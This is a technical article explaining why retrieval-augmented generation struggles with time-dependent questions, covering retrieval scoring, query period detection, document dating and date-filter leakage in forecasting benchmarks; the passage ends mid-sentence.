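# Why retrieval-augmented generation struggles with questions about time

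## How a language model answers from retrieved documents

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program picks a few pieces of text from a large collection, such as a company's files or a news archive, and gives them to a language model along with a question. The model then uses the text to write an answer, often with citations.

Retrieval-augmented generation exists because a language model learns from a fixed body of text and then stops learning. The training cutoff is the date after which that text contains little or nothing. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes such models as frozen snapshots. The snapshot lacks an election held a month after the cutoff, private documents, and obscure facts that the training text barely covered. Developers can retrain the model, but adding a file to a document collection is far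 quicker and cheaper.

RAG in its present form dates from 2020. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz et al., 2020) showed that a search step could rank text by learned numerical representations alone, without matching words. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez et al., 2020) joined that search step to a text-generating model and gave the combination its name.

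Lewis and colleagues also ran a small test with questions whose answers had changed over time. They listed 82 world leaders who had changed between December 2016 and December 2018, built a searchable index from Wikipedia as it stood in each of those months, and asked questions such as "Who is the President of Peru?". The system named the 2016 leader in 70% of cases with the 2016 index, and the 2018 leader in 68% with the 2018 index. It named the 2016 leader in only 12% of cases with the 2018 index, and the 2018 leader in 4% with the 2016 index. The model stayed the same, so swapping the documents was enough to change its answers. But the test was easy because each index held a single snapshot of Wikipedia, whereas a system searching a news archive has to choose between articles from many years.

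### One question and three passages

Take an invented town, Larkhaven, whose mayor has changed twice. Ada Brandt took office in March 2012, Tomas Oduya in March 2018 and Irene Vasko on 3 March 2025. Vasko still holds the post in December 2026, when a resident asks: "Who is the mayor of Larkhaven?" The local news archive contains, among much else, these three pieces of text:

- **The 2014 passage**, published on 13 May 2014: "Ada Brandt, mayor of Larkhaven since 2012, opened the new harbour bridge on Monday."
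- **The 2021 passage**, published on 9 June 2021: "Tomas Oduya is the mayor of Larkhaven. Oduya succeeded Ada Brandt, who held the office from 2012 to 2018."
- **The 2025 passage**, published on 4 March 2025: "Irene Vasko took the oath as mayor of Larkhaven on 3 March 2025, ending Tomas Oduya's seven years in the post."

Before anyone can search the archive, a program has to split its documents into passages, the short pieces that the system indexes and retrieves. Whole articles are too long to pass on many at once, and most of an article usually has nothing to do with the question. Both 2020 systems cut English Wikipedia into blocks of 100 words, which gave about 21 million passages. Karpukhin and colleagues put the article's title in front of every block, so that a passage from the middle of an article still showed what it was about. The textbook by van Duijn and colleagues recommends cutting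 at sentence or section boundaries, with a small overlap, and storing details such as headings, authors and timestamps alongside the text. The timestamp matters for questions about time because a newspaper prints the date once, at the top, and a passage from further down the article loses it unless the program copies it over.

### Scoring by shared words

The retriever is the component that scores passages against a question and returns the best-scoring ones. One family of retrievers counts shared words, and its standard formula, BM25, goes back to the 1990s. For a question $q$ and a passage $d$ it adds up one term for every word $t$ of the question:

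$$\text{BM25}(q,d)=\sum_{t\in q}\text{IDF}(t)\cdot\frac{f\,(k_1+1)}{f+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|d|}{\text{avgdl}}\right)}$$

Here $f$ is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, $|d|$ is the passage's length and avgdl is the average passage length in the collection. IDF, the inverse document frequency, measures how rare the word is by taking the logarithm of the number of passages in the collection divided by the number that contain the word. "The" occurs in nearly every passage, so its IDF is close to zero, while an unusual place name has a high IDF. The constant $k_1$, typically between 1.2 and 2.0, limits how much repeating a word raises the score, and $b$, typically 0.75, sets the penalty for long passages.

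Only "mayor" and "Larkhaven" in the resident's question contribute much to the score. Each of the three passages contains each word once, so their scores differ only because of length. Suppose the average passage in the archive has 18 words, with $k_1$ at 1.2 and $b$ at 0.75. The fraction in the formula is then 1.10 for the 2014 passage (14 words), 0.98 for the 2021 passage (19 words) and 0.94 for the 2025 passage (21 words). BM25 ranks the passages from oldest to newest because the item about the bridge happens to be short.

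### Scoring by meaning

Word matching has an obvious weakness, which Karpukhin and colleagues illustrate with the question "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?". A passage about the actor who played "the villain Sauron" answers it without containing the words "bad guy". Their retriever therefore compares embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, so that texts of similar meaning lie close together. In their system one neural network turns each passage into 768 numbers and another does the same for the question. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

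$$\cos(\vec q,\vec d)=\frac{\vec q\cdot\vec d}{\|\vec q\|\,\|\vec d\|}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists position by position and adds the products. Dividing by the bottom removes the effect of their magnitudes, so the result depends only on how closely the lists point in the same direction. Karpukhin and colleagues used only the top part, the dot product, after finding that other measures performed comparably.

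Training determines what "close" means. For each training question, the researchers supplied one passage with the answer and several without it, then adjusted both networks to make the question's embedding closest to that of the passage with the answer. Because neither network processes a question and a passage together, the system is somewhat less accurate, but it can compute all 21 million passage embeddings in advance and encode only the question when somebody asks it.

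This retriever does little better than BM25 on the Larkhaven question. All three passages are about the town's mayor, so their embeddings are all close to the question's, and changing the year shifts an embedding only slightly.

Which of the two methods retrieves better depends on the questions and the collection. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, Karpukhin and colleagues found a passage containing the answer among the top 20 for 78.4% of questions with embeddings and 59.1% with BM25. On SQuAD, whose question writers were looking at the passage and so reused its words, BM25 did better, with 68.8% against 63.2% for embeddings. Lewis and colleagues also found BM25 slightly ahead on a fact-checking task. They suspected that word matching suits claims full of names, and questions about office-holders are full of names too.

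More recent evidence leans towards BM25 for large collections. In *BM25 Wins at Scale*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested 500 questions on a simulated company archive, which they enlarged in steps from 1,144 to 511,959 documents. As the archive grew, scores for answers based on BM25 fell from 74.7 to 50.5, and scores for those based on embeddings fell from 58.1 to 29.9. The embedding model was small and the company was fictional, so the size of the gap may be different in other settings. The test is unusually relevant to questions about time because the researchers placed 326 traps in even the smallest archive. These were documents on the same subject as a right one that reported the wrong version, date or decision.

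Many systems search by both exact wording and meaning, then merge the two rankings. They usually use reciprocal rank fusion, which raises a passage's score if it ranks high in either list, so an exact match on a name and a match in meaning both count.

### Reranking, and why so few passages reach the reader

The merged list is only roughly ordered, so a reranker, a slower and more accurate model, reorders the retriever's first candidates. The usual type is a cross-encoder. *BIM Information Extraction Through LLM-based Adaptive Exploration* (2026) explains that a cross-encoder encodes the question and a candidate passage jointly and scores the pair. It can therefore respond to how particular words in the question relate to particular words in the passage. Because its scores depend on the question, they can't be computed in advance, and running it over millions of passages for every query would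 take far too long. The reranker therefore scores only the candidates that the retriever has already selected.

The reader, the model that answers from the retrieved text, receives only the top passages in the reordered list. The number of passages kept is the rank cutoff, written $k$ (unrelated to BM25's $k_1$). The sample program in the textbook by van Duijn and colleagues fetches 200 candidates and keeps 8. The pipeline in *A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering* (2026) fetches up to 150, keeps 6, and packs them into at most 1,200 tokens, the word fragments that models process. Karpukhin and colleagues used larger values of $k$, between 20 and 100, but from a collection of 21 million passages.

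One reason to keep $k$ small is that the operator pays for every token the reader processes. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, answering from the top five BM25 passages used about 5,800 tokens per question. A language model that explored the same files on its own, without an index, used 226,000 per question even in the smallest archive.

Retrieval systems still select passages even though models can now accept very long inputs. *ChunkRank* (2026) reports that context windows, the amount of text a model can take in at once, range from 128,000 tokens for GPT-4 to 10 million for Llama 4 Scout. It argues that documents still need to be split at either size, because cost rises with length and models handle position less well in long inputs. The full company archive in the scaling experiment held 601 million tokens, sixty times Llama 4 Scout's window.

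Retrieving more passages makes it more likely that the right answer is among them, but it also brings in similar text that can distract the model. When Lewis and colleagues increased the number of passages, one of their model's two variants kept improving on open-domain questions, while the other peaked at ten. Outdated passages seem to be especially harmful. *HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025), which presents a set of test questions about facts that have changed, reports that an outdated passage lowered the performance of the models tested by at least 20%, even when the current passage was also provided. Those were open models from 2024, and stronger ones may cope better.

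A program then assembles a prompt from the question and the chosen passages, ideally with each passage's source and date, and instructs the language model to cite its evidence or to decline if there is too little. The model can still draw on what it learned in training. Lewis and colleagues found that their system correctly answered 11.8% of the Natural Questions for which no retrieved document contained the answer. Relying on training is useful for a question about a capital city but risky for one about a mayor, because the name the model learned may be as old as the training cutoff.

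When BM25 ranks the documents and $k$ is 1, the model tells the resident of Larkhaven that the mayor is Ada Brandt, who left office more than eight years earlier. When $k$ is 3, the retrieved documents include all three names, and a careful reader could compare the dates and pick Vasko.

### Questions about a date and questions about now

The resident's question is a present-anchored question, meaning it is about the present without saying so. Its correct answer was Brandt in 2015, Oduya in 2020 and Vasko in 2026, though the wording never changed. A dated question names its period, as in "Who was the mayor of Larkhaven in 2016?", so its answer stays the same. Ouyang and colleagues make the same distinction with two questions about the US presidency, one that includes the year 2023 and one that just asks who the president is.

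Some questions about a particular period name it indirectly. *It's High Time* (Piryani, Abdallah and colleagues, 2025), a survey of question answering that involves time, gives the example "Who was Prime Minister of the UK when the Berlin Wall fell?" The system must work out the year before it can look for the person. Many other questions have no period at all. *Adaptive Temporal Retrieval for Time-Sensitive Question Answering* (Agarwal, Kumar and Kumar, 2026) describes a system that sorts questions into current, historical and timeless before it searches, because favoring any particular year would only hurt when the question is about something like the chemical formula of water.

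Documents are harder to date, because a passage can have several different dates. Its publication date is the one given in the document. Its event date is when the events it describes took place. Piryani and colleagues mention, for example, a news article published in 2013 about the 2010 Academy Awards. The validity period applies to a single statement and is the time during which that statement is true.

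| Passage | Publication date | Event date | Statement about the office | Validity period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 13 May 2014 | 12 May 2014 (bridge opening) | Brandt is mayor | March 2012 to March 2018 |
| 2021 | 9 June 2021 | 2018 (change of mayor) | Oduya is mayor | March 2018 to March 2025 |
| 2025 | 4 March 2025 | 3 March 2025 (oath) | Vasko is mayor | From March 2025 |

The journalist who wrote about the bridge in 2014 could not have known when Brandt would leave. The text that states a fact usually omits the end of the fact's validity period, which appears only in a later document, if at all. The 2021 passage also contains the statement that Brandt held the office from 2012 to 2018, which stays true because it includes its own dates.

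That sentence is also the best evidence for the question about 2016, although none of the three passages was published that year. The 2014 passage names the right person but doesn't show whether Brandt stayed two more years. The 2021 passage does, but a search limited to articles published in 2016 would miss it. The 2021 passage is a poor source for the question about the present, because its opening sentence states without qualification an answer that has been wrong since March 2025.

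### A score with no term for time

A fact such as who holds an office is true only for a period, but the BM25 formula and cosine similarity contain no term for time. A year can therefore affect either score only as another word in the text. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the passage nearest to a question may be a true sentence about another year. This is a date mismatch, in which the retrieved text fits the question's subject but not its period. Such an error is harder to notice than a passage about the wrong town, because a passage about a former mayor reads like a good answer.

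A search of an archive is also more likely to return passages from the past than current ones. Suppose the Larkhaven paper has mentioned the mayor equally often in every year since March 2012. By December 2026, Vasko's term accounts for only about one eighth of those mentions. If the score does not depend on dates, and five passages are drawn from a large archive effectively at random with respect to time, the chance that none of them is from Vasko's term is about 53%.

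Search researchers faced the problem of time long before RAG. In *Time-Based Language Models* (2003), Li and Croft observed that some queries call for the newest documents while others concern a past period. They suggested, for example, that most documents relevant to "star wars" could date from the Reagan years. For queries seeking the newest documents, they included a document's age in the ranking. They also noted that the answer to "Who is the prime minister of Australia?" depends on time, and hoped to build a slider that would change the answer as the user moved it. In *Answering General Time-Sensitive Queries* (2008), Dakka, Gravano and Ipeirotis extended the idea to any period in a news archive. Their method counts the articles that match a query on each day, finds the peaks, such as March 2004 for "Madrid bombing", and favours documents from those days.

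Little of this is part of the standard pipeline. In the version that van Duijn and colleagues describe, the program stores timestamps when it indexes the documents and prefers recent sources when it assembles the final prompt. The ranking happens between these two steps and doesn't use time. If the 2025 passage isn't among the first 200 candidates, a preference for recent sources at the end cannot bring it back. For the question about 2016, that preference points to the wrong mayor. Piryani and colleagues conclude that retrieval is often the main bottleneck in answering questions about time.

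## Working out which period a question asks about

Because the ranking formulas ignore time, a system has to work out the period from the question before it searches. It first decides whether the answer depends on time at all, and then which period matters. Here are five questions about Larkhaven, all asked on Saturday 5 December 2026:

| Question | Period | What the system needs to know |
|---|---|---|
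| Who was the mayor in 2016? | 2016 | Only the wording |
| Who was the mayor last year? | 2025 | Today's date |
| Who was the mayor when the harbour bridge opened? | May 2014 | When the bridge opened |
| Who is the mayor? | December 2026 | Today's date, and that mayors change |
| Whom should we invite to open the fair on the town's behalf? | December 2026 | That the answer depends on who is mayor |

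The question about last year has two correct answers, because Oduya held the office until 3 March 2025 and Vasko held it afterwards.

### Dates, relative dates and events

The period is easy to identify when the question states a year. A temporal tagger, such as SUTime or HeidelTime, finds time expressions by matching patterns and converts them to calendar dates. The system can then add the date to the query or apply a date filter, which removes documents whose recorded date lies outside a chosen range.

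A relative expression also needs a reference date and a rule for interpreting it. *SAG-Mem-1.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes such rules for old messages that have been retrieved. "Last week" means the previous calendar week, Monday to Sunday, and "last" before a weekday means the nearest such day strictly before the date of the message. For a question, the reference date is the day it is asked. If that day is 5 December 2026, the same rules turn "last week" into 23 to 29 November and "last Friday" into 4 December, though some people would mean 27 November. *A Question Answering Dataset for Temporal-Sensitive Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) stores a date with each question in its test set because "this year" has no fixed meaning without one.

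Taggers are much less useful when a question refers to a period through an event. *Efficient Temporal-aware Matryoshka Adaptation for Temporal Information Retrieval* (2026) used a language model to label training data. The prompt included a warning that the tagger SUTime finds only explicit time expressions, so the model had to look for events itself.

Query rewriting can replace the event with its date. *Q-TIE* (2026) presents a reranking method that scores time separately from meaning, and uses a language model to turn "the 23rd Winter Olympics" into "February 2018" from memory. The method did poorly on questions that involve several events without this step. Adding it made the method better than the alternatives tested, but the results still lacked the right text for almost half of the questions. Rewriting from memory also fails for events the model never learned about, such as the opening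 of Larkhaven's bridge. The system would have to look up the dates of those events first.

### Whether the answer changes, and how fast

Words such as "latest", "current" and "now" indicate that a question is about the present. "Who is the mayor?" is also about the present but has no such word, so the system has to recognise that mayors change.

*Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (Pletenev, Marina and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models judge whether the answer to a question will change over time. The researchers collected 4,757 questions, most of them from users of a chat assistant, and had linguists label each answer as stable or changeable. GPT-4.1 scored 0.807 on F1, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms, while random guessing scored 0.637. A small classifier trained on the questions scored 0.906. It made mistakes on superlatives, such as classifying the answer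 to "What is the most popular social network in the world?" as stable. It also made mistakes on questions about 2023 and 2024, because it had no information about the current date and so couldn't tell whether those years were over.

The same researchers put 400 of the questions to GPT-4o through its web interface and recorded when it searched. Whether the answer could change over time was a far better predictor of a search than any measure of how uncertain language models were about the answer. Questions with changeable answers are common even in tests that treat the answers as fixed. The classifier marked 18% of a sample from Natural Questions as changeable.

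A yes-or-no label doesn't show how old a document can be before it is useless. In *How often do Answers Change?*, Piryani, Mert and Jatowt (2026) therefore sorted 4,031 questions into twelve classes, from answers that change within an hour to answers that never change. The best of the six open models tested chose the exact class for 52% of questions and was within one class for 79%. Some of the error may come from the reference labels, which a language model produced and people agreed with only 76% of the time. For some questions, the class also depends on circumstances. The leader of the Olympic medal table, for example, can change several times a day during the Games and then stays the same for years. When the researchers described two situations that called for different classes, the best model got both right in only 15% of cases.

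### Knowing today's date and the training cutoff

A language model doesn't know the date unless a program puts it in the prompt. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) measured which year open models assume when they aren't given the date. They asked models for the year directly, and also gave them openings such as "In 1960 there" and noted the year at which the most likely next word switched from "was" to "is" or "will". For models trained to follow instructions, both methods gave a year within one year of the end of the training data. If such a model's data ended in 2024 and it took 2024 to be the present, it would interpret "last year" as 2023, when a user asking in 2026 would mean 2025.

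Putting the year in the prompt only partly solves this. Researchers trained a small model, OLMo2-1B, with a stated year in its prompt and tested it with 351 different years. When asked for the current year, it gave the stated one in 94.6% of cases, but its verb tenses matched that year in only 1.7%. Qwen3.5-27B did best of the other models tested, always giving the stated year and using matching tenses in 53% of cases. The study didn't look at search queries, but it suggests that a model can report the right date and still write as if the year were earlier.

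*BLINDTOCHANGE* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) includes at least one clear example of a model putting the wrong year in a search query. The prompt gave the current date and instructed models to interpret words such as "latest" relative to it. When a user wanted veteran car builders as guest curators for a show, DeepSeek-V4-Pro searched for "Ed Iskenderian alive 2025", found articles about his 103rd and 104th birthdays, and recommended him. He had died on 4 February 2026. The paper doesn't report how often models make this error.

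The model also needs its training cutoff date to search for whatever may have changed since. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) estimated cutoffs by asking models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and finding the dates at which their scores dropped. For GPT-OSS-120B, the drop came in September 2023, but OpenAI had given the cutoff as July 2024 and the model's own answer was September 2021. Claude Sonnet 4 had two drops, in February 2023 and December 2024, so its knowledge of the period between them was patchy.

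A cutoff set too late can make a model skip a necessary search. If GPT-OSS-120B relied on OpenAI's date, it would treat an election in early 2024 as covered by its training data. It also declined to answer only 32% of questions about events after September 2023, so it often guessed. A cutoff set too early is a much smaller problem because it mostly causes extra searches.

### Requests that never mention time

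Some requests depend on a recent event that the user doesn't mention and may not know about. Phukan and colleagues asked Gemini 3.1 Pro, with search switched on, for a five-day itinerary in Normandy. The itinerary included the Bayeux Tapestry Museum, which is closed until October 2027. When they asked about the museum by name, the model found the closure and suggested alternatives.

Their benchmark, BlindToChange, measures this difference with pairs of questions about the same event. A direct probe asks about the change, for example whether Anne Hidalgo, who left office on 28 March 2026, is currently mayor of Paris. In the matching indirect probe, the user wants leaders of major European capitals to sign a pledge about the "15-minute city" on behalf of their cities. The question never mentions Hidalgo, but she is an obvious candidate.

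The researchers collected 2,078 deaths and 751 departures from office from Wikidata, a public database of facts. These events occurred between February and June 2026, after the models' reported training cutoffs. A language model wrote five indirect probes for each event. The researchers kept a probe for a model only if that model, with search switched off, recommended the person in all three attempts. They then switched search on and checked whether the model still recommended the person. They tested most models on 200 probes about deaths and 200 about departures.

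They tested eight models released between February and May 2026, at low and high reasoning effort. Six of them could use their developer's own search tool, and all eight also ran with a shared tool that recorded every query. At high effort, nearly every combination of model and tool answered at least 96.5% of the direct probes about deaths correctly. Accuracy on indirect probes was much lower. The median drops, in percentage points, were:

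| Event | Search tool | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | Developer's own | 40.5 | 27.5 |
| Deaths | Shared | 42.5 | 21.8 |
| Departures from office | Developer's own | 18.7 | 15.0 |
| Departures from office | Shared | 13.0 | 8.2 |

At high effort with the developers' own tools, GPT-5.4 avoided recommending the dead person in 92% of cases, Claude Opus 4.7 in 69%, and MiMo-V2.5-Pro in 34.5%.

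When models failed, it was usually because they never checked. In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and effort that the researchers examined with the shared tool, at least three quarters of the failures on deaths came from runs that didn't search at all or searched only about other parts of the request. For example, a user wanted to commission a new work from a British artist known for drawing on an iPad. Qwen3.7-Max ran four searches about iPad landscapes and recommended David Hockney, who had died on 11 June 2026.

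On the probes about deaths, Claude Opus 4.7 ran no search 68% of the time at low effort and 23% of the time at high effort. When it ran at least two searches, it was right almost 80% of the time at either setting. Higher effort helped the models mainly because they checked more often. The smaller drop for departures from office also fits this explanation, since models checked whether someone still held a post more often than whether someone was still alive.

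The researchers deliberately selected requests that each model got wrong without searching, so these figures don't mean that a quarter of ordinary requests go wrong. They do show that a general instruction isn't enough, because the prompt used with the shared tool already told models to search whenever a fact might have changed since their cutoff. A classifier that reads only the question wouldn't help much either, since nothing in "Suggest a five-day itinerary in Normandy" indicates that a museum is closed.

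It would be better to check the draft answer. The system could list the draft's assumptions, such as that the museum is open, and search for evidence on each one. Phukan and colleagues expect that telling the system to verify these assumptions would help, but they didn't test this. Checking them all would take many searches, because every rejected candidate needs a replacement that also has to be checked. They suggest giving priority to assumptions that are likely to be out of date or that matter most to the answer. Checking assumptions would still miss some changes. If a drought has driven the animals away from a safari reserve, checking that the reserve is open won't reveal the problem.

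### From a period to a date window

Once a system has identified the period, it has to set how far from that period a document's date can be. Agarwal and colleagues tested one approach in November 2026 with their system TempoRAG, which uses a small classifier, called the router, to sort questions into current, historical and timeless. The system skips the search only if the router predicts that none is needed and the question matches a fixed list of trivia, such as "2 + 2".

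For a current question, the system takes the passages that share the most words with the question and puts the newest first. For a historical question, it keeps passages within a window around the target date. The width depends on how precisely the question gives the time:

| Time cue in the question | Example | Initial window, years either side | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A full date | "on 12 May 2014" | 0.35 | 1.5 |
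| Part of a year | "in late 2016" | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| A year alone | "in 2016" | 1 | 4 |
| A decade | "in the 2010s" | 5 | 8 |
| The past, with no year given | "the first mayor" | 3 | 8 |

If no passage falls inside the window, the program multiplies the window's width by 1.5, adds a quarter of a year and tries again, up to the maximum width. If a question gives only a year, the program treats it as 15 June of that year. It has no rule for "last year", so it cannot give that phrase a target date.

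The window applies to dates in the text as well as to the date stored with the passage. In the question about Larkhaven's mayor in 2016, the 2021 passage passes the filter because it states that Brandt held office "from 2012 to 2018", which includes 2016. A filter that checked only whether the stored date was within two years of 2016 would remove that passage and keep the 2014 one, which is weaker evidence.

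Agarwal and colleagues compared TempoRAG with a fixed two-year filter of this kind, with standard retrieval that ignored dates, and with a decay ranker, which lowers a passage's score gradually as its year gets further from the target. They used three sets of questions. Two were generated from templates, and one of these covered six subjects, such as the CEO of Apple, that they had left out of that set's training questions. The third came from TimeQA, a collection of questions about dated facts in Wikipedia. The scores for the generated questions are exact match, the share of answers identical to the reference answer after normalising spelling and punctuation. The TimeQA score is roughly the share of questions for which the sentence the system chose contained the answer.

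| Test | Standard retrieval | Fixed two-year filter | Decay ranker | TempoRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 77 generated questions | 0.649 | 0.935 | 0.662 | 0.948 |
| 193 questions on held-out subjects | 0.332 | 0.684 | 0.358 | 0.762 |
| 500 TimeQA questions | 0.260 | 0.270 | 0.234 | 0.296 |

On the generated questions, using dates made a large difference, but TempoRAG beat the simple filter by only one question. On the held-out subjects, it answered 15 questions that the filter missed and missed none that the filter answered. The variable window doesn't explain that gain, because TempoRAG still scored 0.762 when the researchers gave it a fixed two-year window. The two systems also ranked the remaining passages by different formulas, which may account for the gain. On TimeQA, TempoRAG's advantage over the filter could be chance, but its advantage over the decay ranker is statistically clear.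 The decay ranker ran without the reranker that the other systems used, though, so decay may not be the cause of its low scores.

The researchers also trained a larger router on about 80,000 questions so that it would not need the trivia list. A language model labelled these questions, and among those naming a given year from 2015 to 2021, it marked between 17% and 63% as current, depending on the year. A router trained on those labels treated "In 2022, who held the position of CEO of Twitter / X?" as a question about the present. The researchers fixed this with a rule that questions about 2024 or earlier are historical. The final router did no better or worse than the original on any of the 770 test questions.

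All of this evidence comes from small tests. The main generated collection had 803 passages, and the TimeQA collection had 5,931, all taken from the sampled questions' pages. The system copied its answers from the text, so the results may not carry over to a language model that writes its own answers. Agarwal and colleagues set the window widths and scoring weights by hand, and wrote some rules after looking at failures on TimeQA. They also fixed "today" at 1 October 2025. The router had already seen the held-out subjects in the main training set.

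TimeQA also shows how a date filter can make retrieval worse. About 11% of its passages had no date that the program could find, so they were given a placeholder date of 1 January 1970. Another 11% were dated to the subject's year of birth. The fixed filter could therefore remove a passage that named the right year. On average, its top five results included 39% of the relevant passages, compared with 47% for standard retrieval, which used no dates.

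## Establishing the date of a document

Once a system has identified the period a question is about, it has to compare that period with the date of each document. That date is often a guess, because a web page may have several dates, a wrong one or none, and the indexing program still has to assign one.

### Where the date comes from

The obvious place to look for a web page's date is its metadata, the labelled information in its code that readers don't see. News sites commonly include the fields datePublished and dateModified. Google asks website owners to fill in such fields, to show a matching date on the page, and never to use the date of the event that the page describes. However, Google (2019) noted that some publishers show no clear date, leave out the metadata or get the time zone wrong. Google therefore estimates the date it shows beside a search result from several clues.

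Metadata can also be imprecise. *ReGKG-2025* (2026) describes how researchers used metadata to reconstruct 19 missing days of GDELT, a database of world news. For 15.7% of the records, their program found a day but no time, and it set the time to midnight for most of these. That hardly matters for a question about 2016, but it could put two reports from the same election night in the wrong order.

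The visible text often has a date too, but people write dates in many ways. The 2025 passage about Larkhaven appeared on 4 March, which a British paper might print as 04/03/2025 and an American program would read as 3 April. *Predicting the descent into extremism and terrorism* (2025) had to date quotations from Wikiquote. Some dates put the day first and others the month, some had two-digit years, and some had no year because it was in a heading elsewhere on the page. When an entry had several dates, the researchers used the earliest, which was usually right because an article appears after the speech it quotes. The same rule would date the 2021 Larkhaven passage to 2012, a year it mentions only in passing. TempoRAG made a similar mistake when it dated some passages to the subject's year of birth.

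Many news sites put the date in the web address. *Focused Crawl of Web Archives to Build Event Collections* (2018) gives the example of a CNN story about wildfires whose address contains 2017/12/09. The program in that study looks for dates in the address and the page's code and keeps the earliest. An address normally stays the same when an editor changes the text, so it doesn't reveal updates.

If a document has no date anywhere, a system can use the day a crawler, a program that collects web pages, first saved it. *AlphaBet* (2026), a forecasting system that searches a news archive, uses the crawl time when an article's metadata has no date. *Carbon Dating The Web* (2013) used Google's crawl dates similarly, because crawlers find most new pages quickly. In *ReGKG-2025*, the median delay between publication and capture was 1.2 hours for Common Crawl and 5.7 hours for the Wayback Machine,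 two large web archives. But *It's All About The Cards* (2021), a study of metadata in archived news, warns against treating the capture time as the publication date. For example, if a crawler first found the Larkhaven bridge story in 2026, the story would appear twelve years newer than it is.

The crawl date still gives the latest possible date for a text, because a saved copy can't contain anything written later. In 2.9% of the records in *ReGKG-2025*, the stated publication time came after the capture, so either the program had picked the wrong date or the page had changed. Events mentioned in the text give the earliest possible date. The 2021 passage includes the end of Brandt's term in 2018, so if a crawler saved it in July 2021, it must have been written between those dates.

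### Pages that change and pages without dates

Even a correctly dated page can change after that date. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (Chai, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the Yahoo Finance page with Apple's historical share prices. The table keeps growing, but the page's address and its date in the search index stay the same.

Storing either the publication date or the modification date of a document causes errors. With the publication date, an updated page looks older than its contents. With the modification date, old text can look new. Suppose the Larkhaven paper corrected a spelling mistake in its 2014 bridge story last week. The modification date would be in 2026, and a system that prefers recent pages could name Brandt as the current mayor. The same could happen if the paper moved its archive to a new website and the software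 gave every article the date of the move. Storing both dates at least lets a program detect when they are far apart.

Many search results have no date. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) collected results from four commercial search services for 150 questions from prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Only 36.8% of about 102,000 documents came with a publication date. In the last round of collection for each question, Parallel supplied dates for 56% of its results, Serper for 55%, Exa for 39% and Tavily for none. Of the dated documents, 6.7% had a date that was clearly wrong because it was later than the day the researchers retrieved them. Most of these were pages about an upcoming event, such as a match, listed with the event's date instead of their publication date.

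A date filter must either remove undated pages, and lose much of the evidence, or keep them. Keeping them can mislead the model that answers the question as well as the retriever. In one case that Tao and colleagues examined, Claude Sonnet 5 treated undated pages about a 2018 win as evidence about a match that had not yet been played.

### An audit of date-restricted search

The best measurements of these errors come from research on forecasting. Testing a forecaster on future events takes months, so researchers often use questions whose outcomes they already know and restrict the forecaster's search to pages from before each question opened. If a page in the results contains information from after the question opened, the date restriction has failed.

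Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, warned that searches limited to pages from before a certain date were likely to return later information, because publishers update pages without changing the date, search engines often don't know when a page first appeared, and old pages display new comments, advertisements and sidebars. In one example, they searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese organisation that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and limited the results to January to September of that year. One result was dated 14 January 2024 but highlighted the prize. The paper gave only individual examples, which don't show how often the problem occurs.

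In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested search engines' date filters on 393 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that had resolved between 2021 and 2025. For each question, a language model wrote 10 to 20 search queries, and the researchers collected about 100 pages through Google with its "before:" filter set to the day the question opened. They repeated this with DuckDuckGo's date filter, which returned usable results for 389 of the questions.

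In total they fetched 38,879 pages from Google and 34,454 from DuckDuckGo. About a third contained information from after the cutoff date, 33.2% for Google and 34.5% for DuckDuckGo. Much of it was harmless, so the researchers scored each page from 0 to 4 according to how much its later information helped to answer the question. The percentages are the share of questions with at least one page at that score or higher:

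| Score | Later information on the page | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, or irrelevant to the question | – | – |
| 1 | On the topic, but no help | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| 2 | A weak hint | 94.1% | 96.1% |
| 3 | A major clue, or the answer to part of the question | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| 4 | The answer itself | 41.0% | 54.8% |

The errors were more common for older cutoffs. For questions that opened in 2021 or 2022, between 46% and 48% of pages contained later information. For questions from 2025, the figure was about 27%, probably because publishers had less time to update the pages.

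The later information got into the search results in four ways. First, some pages had been updated since they were published. One question, opened in November 2021, was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. Google returned a missile database that had first appeared in 2017 but now listed launches up to 2023. Second, some pages displayed links to newer articles. For the same question, the search found a 2016 article with nothing new in its main text, but a list of related articles beside it mentioned a launch in December 2023.

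Wrong metadata also let later information into search results. For a November 2021 question about whether another state would join NATO, one result was labeled as last updated in 2020 but mentioned that Finland had joined in 2023. A program that checked the page's stated date would have let it through.

The last route is less obvious because the clue is an omission. For the question of whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024, Google returned a CNN timeline of the conflict that ran to 2025 and included no war. The researchers never scored such an omission above 3. The timeline's web address contains "2025/06", so a program that read the address could have rejected the page.

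A language model, gpt-oss-120b, scored each page after receiving the question, its answer, the cutoff date and the page. To check its scores, two people scored 134 pages and settled their disagreements by discussion. When scores of 0 and 1 were counted as the same, the model agreed with them on 76.1% of the pages. Its quadratic weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises large differences more heavily and equals 1 when all scores match, was 0.85, so most disagreements were between neighbouring scores. Its F1 for pages that gave the answer away was 0.82. The researchers had used the 134 pages while refining the model's instructions, so agreement on new pages might be lower.

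They then tested how much the leaked information helped a forecaster, using the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the forecast probability $p$ and the outcome $y$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

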